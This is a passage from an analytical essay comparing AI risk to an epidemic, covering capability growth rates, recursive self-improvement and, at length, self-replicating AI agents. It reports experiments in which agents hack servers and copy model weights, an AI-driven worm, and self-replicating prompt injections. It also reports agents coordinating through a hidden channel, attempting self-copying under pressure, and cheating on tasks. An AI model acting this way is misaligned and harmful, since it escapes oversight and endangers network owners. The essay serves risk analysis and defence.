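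Later events give each of them some support. Krakovna has since added Britain's delay in responding to the Alpha variant around Christmas 2020 as another example of failing to learn, and the Czech response in autumn 2020 fits the same pattern. But she also thought governments reacted faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021, and South Korea's response to COVID-19 drew on laws it had passed after MERS. Institutions seem to learn from a threat mostly when the next one closely resembles it.

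Krakovna also distinguished the response in 2020, when governments had weeks to act, from the years of poor preparation before it, which she thought were the better match for a slow takeoff. The delay factor measures only the effect of the lost weeks, so her argument about institutions could be right even if AI carries no exponential penalty for delay.

### Shumer's essay and its critics

In February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer brought the comparison to a much larger audience with *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He asked readers to remember February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, and suggested that AI was at the same stage of something much bigger. His main evidence came from his own work, where he would describe an app, leave the computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. He expected people in law, finance, medicine and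 other office jobs to have the same experience within one to five years.

He advised individuals to pay for the best model, practise with it for an hour a day and build up savings. So his comparison is mostly about being taken by surprise, and he doesn't argue that each week of government delay multiplies the harm. He recalls the world changing over about three weeks, but that timescale doesn't apply to AI. In three weeks, infections that double every 4 days grow 38-fold, while a quantity that doubles every three months grows by 17%.

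Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both work at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, replied that the pandemic was the wrong comparison. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026), they wrote that AI "isn't a storm or an epidemic" to wait out. They thought Shumer's framing would frighten legislators into restricting a tool that already helps people, such as a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and find the right experts. Shumer was urging people to use AI more, so part of their criticism doesn't apply to him, and a few good stories can't establish that the benefits outweigh the harms. But they are right that comparing AI to a disease leaves out the benefits.

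In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan, who co-hosts a technology talk show, objected that an epidemic follows a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. He expected AI to change society through a series of such curves, with bottlenecks that leave time to adjust. No epidemic grows forever, but a limit on growth makes waiting safe only if growth reaches it before serious harm begins. The first waves of 2020 flattened because people changed their behaviour, long before the virus ran out of people to infect, and the weeks of harmful delay all came early in the curve.

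*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI will spread slowly. They argue that an invention changes society only as organisations adopt it, and that adoption takes decades because people have to reorganise their work around it, as factory owners did with electricity. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, the capability of the newest model is a poor guide to how much it affects people.

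Spending on AI has grown faster than slow adoption would suggest. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Customers are paying more for AI, but they may not have reorganised their work around it. The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a bank to change its procedures.

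### What the growth figures measure

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates this. Its staff time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run each AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

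GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do anything a person can do in two hours. It also doesn't mean that the system works alone for that long.

Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the trend from 2019 to 2025 as slightly less than two doublings a year. Growth has probably been faster recently. METR's earlier chart had a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

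Another measure is the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which the research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). This is an input to AI progress and does not directly measure what AI systems can do. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It expects growth in this capacity to slow.

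*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments. The model designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

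The table applies the delay factor to each measure. A 3.4-fold increase is 1.75 doublings.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in 7 days | Time to grow 3.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in March 2020 | 4 days | 3.4-fold | 7 days |
| Research efficiency (*TasteVal*) | 3 months | 1.05-fold | 5 months |
| Time horizon (METR, earlier chart) | 4 months | 1.04-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents (Epoch AI) | 5.5 months | 1.03-fold | 9.5 months |
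| Computing power of AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 9 months | 1.02-fold | 16 months |

A week of hesitation therefore matters far less for AI than it did in March 2020. But growth during a delay depends on the length of the delay divided by the doubling time, and governments may take much longer to act on AI. In the two months that Shah mentions, an epidemic that doubles every 4 days grows about 33,000-fold, while a quantity that doubles every three months grows 1.6-fold. If a law takes two years to pass, the slower quantity grows 256-fold in that time. Shah's several years are reassuring only if governments use them, and exponential growth bias could make the early growth look unimportant.

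### Whether a doubling means anything

Infections can be counted, so 2,000 infections are twice as many as 1,000, but AI capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Without one, whether AI appears to be improving exponentially depends as much on the scale used as on the AI.

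Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

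The choice of scale also changes the delay factor. If the time horizon doubles every four months, its square doubles every two months, while its logarithm rises by the same amount each month and so isn't exponential. All three scales rank systems in the same order, so the only way to tell which is right for estimating the penalty for delay is to look at the harm itself.

### Three ways capability could turn into harm

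The harm AI capability causes depends on how people use it, which limits it crosses and what defences it meets. The harm from a delayed response differs for each of these factors.

Suppose harm is proportional to capability, which doubles every three months. Fraud might behave roughly like this if better models keep producing more convincing messages. If a government eventually halts the growth, the delay factor applies with a small exponent. Acting a week late leaves the harm 5% higher in every later month, and acting six months late leaves it four times as high.

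But many AI rules would make systems safer to use without slowing their progress, and delaying these rules does not carry the penalty that delaying lockdowns did, however fast capabilities grow. If a rule halved the harm from any given level of capability, introducing it a week late would mean failing to prevent half of that week's harm, but the delay would have no effect afterwards. The loss would be about 0.02% of what the rule would have prevented over the next two years. Acting a week late in March 2020 lost roughly half to three-quarters of the possible benefit, because lockdowns changed the growth itself.

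Now suppose AI does no harm until its capability passes some threshold, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and then does a great deal. Delay may be disastrous if it means the safeguards aren't ready by that point, but otherwise does no harm. No single multiplier describes this, but a government can still estimate the risk of waiting. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next eight doublings, and each takes three months, the chance of being too late rises linearly, by about one percentage point for every week of delay.

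This resembles the contact tracers' tipping point, which an outbreak could pass in 18 hours. AI companies also set thresholds, and outsiders can disagree about whether a system has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the risks from AI that automates research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

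Measurement error makes such a threshold hard to date. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that would move the threshold date by nearly five months either way. As with under-reported infections, the growth rate is more reliable than the level, but dating a threshold requires knowing the level.

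In the third case, defences improve as well. Suppose harm depends on the ratio of attackers' capability to defenders'. If attackers' capability doubles every three months and defenders' every four, the ratio doubles once a year (1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 doublings a month), and a week's delay raises it by about 1%. Waiting doesn't change the ratio if both double at the same rate, and the ratio falls even without restrictions if defences improve faster.

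Defenders may have the same tools as attackers but need longer to install them. If capability doubles every four months, a two-month lag leaves attackers with 1.4 times the defenders' capability. If it doubles every two months, the same lag leaves them with twice the defenders' capability. Faster progress therefore makes the same slow software update more dangerous. The obvious remedy is to shorten the lag, because a general restriction on AI would hold back defenders as well.

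Real harms probably mix all three. The threshold case is the strongest argument for acting early, and would be even if capability grew linearly.

### What drives the growth, and who could stop it

Each infection causes the next, whereas AI capability grows because companies spend money on chips, researchers and data. If one company cancels a model, its rivals can still build something similar. Better models do bring in revenue, which Todd notes pays for more computing power. But this feedback depends on investors, factories and power stations, and it can weaken without any government order. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and that this growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold. Capability could still grow faster than that if researchers find better methods.

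The source of the growth is also much easier to find. Shumer describes a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies, whereas health officials had to look for hundreds of thousands of infected people, many without symptoms. A government that wanted to slow the most advanced work would know which companies to contact, but it might not know what they had built, because companies use stronger models internally than they sell.

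Restrictions on AI can stop capability growth but can't easily reverse it. England could make up for each week of delay with several extra weeks of lockdown, which would bring infections back to their earlier level. A late pause in AI development would leave the newest methods known and any published models in circulation. A longer pause couldn't make up for the delay, which is a reason to act before capabilities reach a dangerous level. The pause would also have to hold for as long as the danger lasts.

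A pause in AI development would be difficult to sustain if rivals carried on. If a leading company or country pauses for a year while a competitor six months behind continues at the same speed, the most advanced capability in the world stands still for six months, until the competitor catches up, and then rises again. New Zealand benefited from its lockdown whatever other countries did, because it could also close its border. A country that stops developing AI can still suffer from systems built elsewhere, so it needs agreements with its rivals, which take time to negotiate.

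Halting AI also means giving up benefits that grow as the technology improves. Letting infections rise brought almost no benefit except immunity, which a vaccine could provide far more safely. Better AI can help patients and scientists, as Chilson and Frazier stress. If benefits and harms both grow in proportion to capability and the benefits are larger, a general halt does more damage the longer it lasts. This is a good argument against a general halt but a weak one against preparing safeguards for a few dangerous uses, which does little harm even if the threat turns out to be distant.

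### Disputed measurements

AI measurements could be wrong in either direction, whereas the case counts officials had in early 2020 were far too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the 5 hours of a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low. But the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if each doubling takes four months.

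The interval was so wide because the test had too few very long tasks that the model could still fail. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks should help, but in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR still describes measurement as increasingly difficult.

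In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compared them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from general test scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

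METR's own caveats explain some of this gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas real work depends on other people and on knowledge of the project. A constant gap would only delay the arrival of a given ability, but a widening one means that useful capability is doubling more slowly than the charts suggest. The right measure for judging danger depends on the task. An AI system can often check for itself whether it has broken into a computer, so test results may be a better guide to that ability than to managing a research project.

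### If AI speeds up AI research

So far the doubling times have stayed fixed. They could shorten if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. An epidemic has no real equivalent, because more infections don't in themselves raise the growth rate, although a new variant such as Alpha can.

METR looked for such a speed-up inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

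Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or the company tunes its models to tests less than other developers do.

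The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took the assessment as a sign that little time is left. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. *TasteVal* also supports his view, since choosing good experiments is a large part of research.

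By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, so the company's position is not entirely settled.

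Models also showed weak judgement in METR's November tests. They designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, but the staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. This is compatible with *TasteVal*, whose tasks gave the models measurable results to aim for. AI may speed up research where success is easy to measure and leave people as the bottleneck elsewhere. Some kind of acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but one company's scores over a year can't establish that it will continue.

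If the acceleration did continue, the penalty for delay would rise. Suppose capability takes four months to double at first and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After two years, capability has grown about 420-fold, compared with 64-fold at a constant rate, and is doubling every 1.7 months. It then grows 1.10-fold during a week's delay, up from 1.04-fold at the start. To match the 3.4-fold penalty for a week's delay in March 2020, capability would have to double every 4 days, about 23 times as fast as the efficiency that *TasteVal* measured.

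## AI agents that copy themselves: the closest match to an epidemic

A self-propagating AI agent is an AI system that can set up running copies of itself on other computers without human help. If agents could do this, the number running could double every 4 days or faster without any improvement in AI capability. Unlike gains in capability, copies can produce more copies, as infections produce more infections, so R, the doubling time and the containment threshold all have direct equivalents.

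*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete replica on other machines without supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), its application code and the software they run on. It also needs fairly powerful hardware, so computers that can host a copy are much scarcer than people who can catch a virus.

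### R for agents

For an agent, R is the average number of new running copies that one copy makes before someone shuts it down. Let N be the number of running copies and K the number of computers that could host one. Each copy makes b new copies a day while suitable computers are plentiful, and defenders shut down copies at a rate of s per copy per day, so a copy lasts 1/s days on average. The population then changes at this rate:

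dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − sN

The factor (1 − N/K) slows growth as copies run out of free computers. While N is small, R is b/s and the doubling time is ln 2/(b − s). The population eventually levels off at K(1 − 1/R) if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the same condition, that agents can persist when they create new instances faster than others take them down.

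Suppose a copy makes 0.8 new copies a day and lasts 10 days. R is then 8, the population doubles about once a day, and it levels off when it occupies seven-eighths of the suitable computers. To stop the growth, defenders would have to find and shut down each copy within 1.25 days on average, or secure seven-eighths of the computers. As with a virus, R alone does not determine how fast the population grows. An agent that makes one copy an hour and lasts 8 hours also has an R of 8, but its population doubles every 48 minutes.

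Money can also limit growth. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy their own servers, which the researchers tested on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market. Suppose an AI agent earns $60 a day, pays $36 a day for its server and needs $240 in advance to rent another. It saves $24 a day, so it can afford one new copy every 10 days, however quickly it could install one. If it lasts 10 days, R is 1, and any drop in income or earlier shutdown would make the population shrink.

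### What a day or a week of delay costs

Suppose defenders discover 100 copies, and the population would level off at 100,000. The table shows how many copies there would be if the defenders responded one day or seven days later.

| Doubling time | Copies after 1 day | Copies after 7 days | Time to reach half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 hours |
| 6 hours | 1,600 | 100,000 | 2.5 days |
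| 1 day | 200 | 11,400 | 10 days |
| 5 days | 115 | 260 | 50 days |

If the number of copies doubles every day, waiting a week makes the population 114 times larger, compared with 3.4 times for an epidemic that doubled every four days. If it doubles every hour, only a response in the first few hours can do much to limit the number of copies. The population stops growing within a day, so waiting a week instead of a day leaves the same number of copies but gives them six more days to do harm.

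Delay matters less once the population is close to its ceiling. With an initial doubling time of one day, waiting an extra day doubles the population at first but adds only 3% two weeks later. A low ceiling limits the effect of delay from the start. If only 200 computers could be taken over, a population of 100 could at most double, however long the delay.

Early action also has a better chance of ending an outbreak completely. In this model, the chance that a single copy and all its descendants die out is 1/R. If R is 2, the chance is 50% for one copy but about 0.1% for ten.

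### From separate skills to working copies

In 2024 METR described rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, developed RepliBench, which separately measures the skills an agent would need: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying in operation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten tries at each. That standard is generous, because an agent with a 7% chance on each independent try has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench also didn't require an agent to do all the steps in sequence.

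Success rates in AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests used simplified tasks, and AISI had no evidence that models had tried to copy themselves spontaneously.

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade then tested the whole sequence. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the model running. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, but the Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

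| Model | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The Claude models could break into an easy target, but Opus 4 then usually failed to transfer the very large files. Opus 4.5 transferred them but usually couldn't get the copy to respond. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, mostly managed both. The smaller Qwen model still failed at every stage except the transfer, but it can run on a single graphics processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

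In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. A person gave one instruction at the start, and the three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each. If every copy made one attempt an hour, succeeded a third of the time and ran for 10 days, R would be about 80.

That is far too high for the real world, because the researchers pointed each agent at an undefended server with suitable hardware. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. If a copy needed 20 days to find and take over a suitable server but lasted only 10, R would be 0.5. The tests measure how quickly agents can copy themselves once they have found a server, but R depends just as much on how rare those servers are.

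### Spread through a whole network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured how a computer worm spread through a network. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, and this one used an AI model to work out how to enter each machine. The researchers released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines, and in 7 days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The rest failed mostly because the agent wrote faulty code, but other copies tried again. Once an agent had control, it made a working copy 88% of the time.

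The number of copies at first grew linearly, by roughly three machines a day, and then slowed. This is an important difference from the early weeks of COVID-19, because each day of delay adds the same few machines. The network may have been too small to show exponential growth, since one copy needs only four doublings to fill half of it. The hardest machines also took many attempts. The hourly doubling implied by a single chain of copies remains an extrapolation until someone tests a much larger network.

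The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, had no antivirus software, and could be reached from every other machine. In the main runs, the copies shared a pool of processors instead of each installing its own model, which may have made them faster. In separate tests, that installation worked in 69% of attempts.

The hardware a copy needs may be getting cheaper. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from spreading across household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. They expect such a population to take days to double, which is plausible given the hardware's speed. A model split across 15 TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens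 to make a copy would need about three days.

In their main copying test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. But the devices had an entry point that required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because it was too large to run on the devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system project, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication or hacking and were engineered to succeed. Kurtzer is right that no small model carried out the whole process on a real device. The forecast assumes that small models will soon match GLM-5.2, an assumption Zhou and Freeman call a rough estimate.

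### Eight months of progress at breaking in

Most real networks are better defended than these, but models have also become better at breaking into defended networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models compromised it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 per run.

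AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test also measured whether they could break in and didn't require them to copy themselves. OpenAI keeps these models' weights on its own systems, so an agent would have to steal them or install an open-weight model instead, as Claude did in the Palisade tests. Still, a limit that looked solid in spring no longer held by winter, so an assessment of R based on last year's models could be badly out of date.

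### Where the comparison with a virus fails

AI agents could spread in several ways, which differ in what limits them and who could stop them:

| What spreads | What limits it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions passed between AI assistants | Number of assistants that obey them | Companies that run the assistants |
| Copies on rented servers | Income | Cloud and payment companies |
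| Copies on hijacked computers | Number of poorly secured, powerful machines | Owners of each machine |

Instructions that spread between AI agents are the closest match to a virus, because they also rely on their host's machinery. A prompt injection is text that tricks an AI system into following someone else's instructions. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that an internal OpenAI testing system found injections that made agents in a simulation copy the injected text into their own emails and files. This kind of spread needs no extra hardware or transfer of model weights. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation, and a company that runs the affected assistants could block the text or switch the assistants off.

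A copy running on a hijacked computer doesn't need a cloud provider or money to rent a server. If it runs an open-weight model, no company can cut off its access to the model. When copies spread through a security flaw, the software's maker can offer every customer a fix at once, which a vaccine maker can't do, but the computers' owners still have to install it. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days, although a fix for the flaw it exploited had been available for months.

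Fixing one weakness also does less against an agent that can look for others. Suppose R is 5 and each vulnerable machine has one of ten equally common weaknesses. A worm that uses only one weakness stops spreading once everyone fixes it. If an agent can use all ten, the same fix lowers R only to 4.5, and defenders would have to fix eight to bring it down to 1. The agents in Guan and colleagues' test also used published descriptions to help them exploit three weaknesses that became public only after their model was trained.

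A virus changes only through chance mutations, but an AI agent can change its methods within a single attack. On several occasions, Guan and colleagues' agents rewrote their own code after failing. The copies also shared what they found, including passwords, and avoided attacking the same machine at the same time. The researchers left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, but a criminal would have no reason to leave them out.

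Copies of a model do not always cooperate. SecurityWeek describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents had to rewrite the same software in three different programming languages. Within four hours they were disabling each other's accounts and attacking each other with self-replicating malware. By contrast, *The Movie We Can't Make* (Herbst, 2026) describes 1,200 instances of an OpenAI model that began coordinating through a hidden channel during an internal evaluation that July. It is a newsletter commentary, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments. In both cases, people started all the agents, so neither group grew by copying itself.

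### Would such a population stay small?

There are good reasons to expect the spread of self-copying agents to slow. Few servers on the open internet have suitable graphics processors, and their owners tend to notice when an expensive machine slows down. An agent that rents servers would have to pay for them by competing with legal AI services, which can use newer models and don't have to hide. If rogue agents became a serious problem, cloud companies would check their customers more carefully, and defenders could use far more computing power than the agents could. The number of rogue copies might therefore fall over several years, even if nobody caught them all.

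The argument about earnings doesn't apply to hijacked computers, since their owners pay for the electricity and hardware. A population also doesn't have to last for years to do harm, as WannaCry showed when it disrupted British hospitals within days. A few hundred copies could do much more damage than a few hundred ordinary worms if each could break into well-defended networks, so the number of copies is a poor measure of the danger.

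A person can tell an agent to spread, as the researchers did in these tests, so agents could spread even if sceptics are right that AI systems have no wish to. AISI's finding of no spontaneous attempts supports the sceptics, but Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. An agent might also copy itself just to finish a job, since METR has found that agents routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

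The sceptics are probably right that rogue agents would struggle to hold a large share of the world's computing power. Their arguments are weaker against the possibility that someone deliberately starts a short outbreak, which is also the case where a delayed response would matter most.

### What an early response would need

The first requirement is faster detection. Air and colleagues note that an agent takes 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, while organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. In 10 days, a population that doubles daily grows about 1,000-fold. Large file transfers and unusual processor use could reveal an agent, but companies that work with AI see both every day. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half its network, which would give defenders more time than older worms did. The researchers expect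 that time to shrink as models and hardware get faster.

Someone must also have the authority to act. After the outbreak near Bergamo, Lombardy and the national government each said the other could have closed Alzano and Nembro. The four countries that the agent crossed in under three hours would each have had to settle who had that authority, and no government could have negotiated an answer in that time. Cloud companies can disconnect their own customers, but household devices belong to millions of people.

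Shutting down most of the copies would only delay their spread. If defenders removed 99% of them and changed nothing else, the population would return to its old size after 6.6 doublings, which is less than a week if it doubles daily. Defenders would also have to secure the machines, or the surviving copies could take them over again. Owners, cloud companies and software makers would all have to act at nearly the same time, which is a reason to rehearse a shutdown.

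Some of the response would have to be automatic. Isolating one suspicious server for an hour does little harm and is easy to reverse, so fairly weak evidence can justify it. Disconnecting a hospital or a whole cloud region on the same evidence could do more harm than the agents. A government could decide in advance how much evidence each step requires and who may order it.

Little of this seems to be in place. AISI tests for self-replication, and Constantin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. OpenAI plans to train future models not to spread prompt injections. But Air and colleagues note that companies have relaxed their rules on self-replication. Anthropic's safety policy once listed self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI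 moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. That may be reasonable if copying is dangerous only when combined with other abilities, such as hacking, but those abilities have improved quickly since.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal requirement to register every copy of an agent as it is made, because agents replicate too quickly for anyone to decide each case. Registered agents would have to report any unregistered ones they encountered. Criminals would ignore the rule, but it could make unregistered copies easier to recognise among the many that companies run legally, though it would not settle who could shut them down.

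Guan and colleagues found that even their contained experiment needed institutional processes that did not yet exist. They worked out with their university who could access the worm, and they informed several Canadian government bodies before publishing. They had time for this because their 33 machines were not connected to anyone else's.
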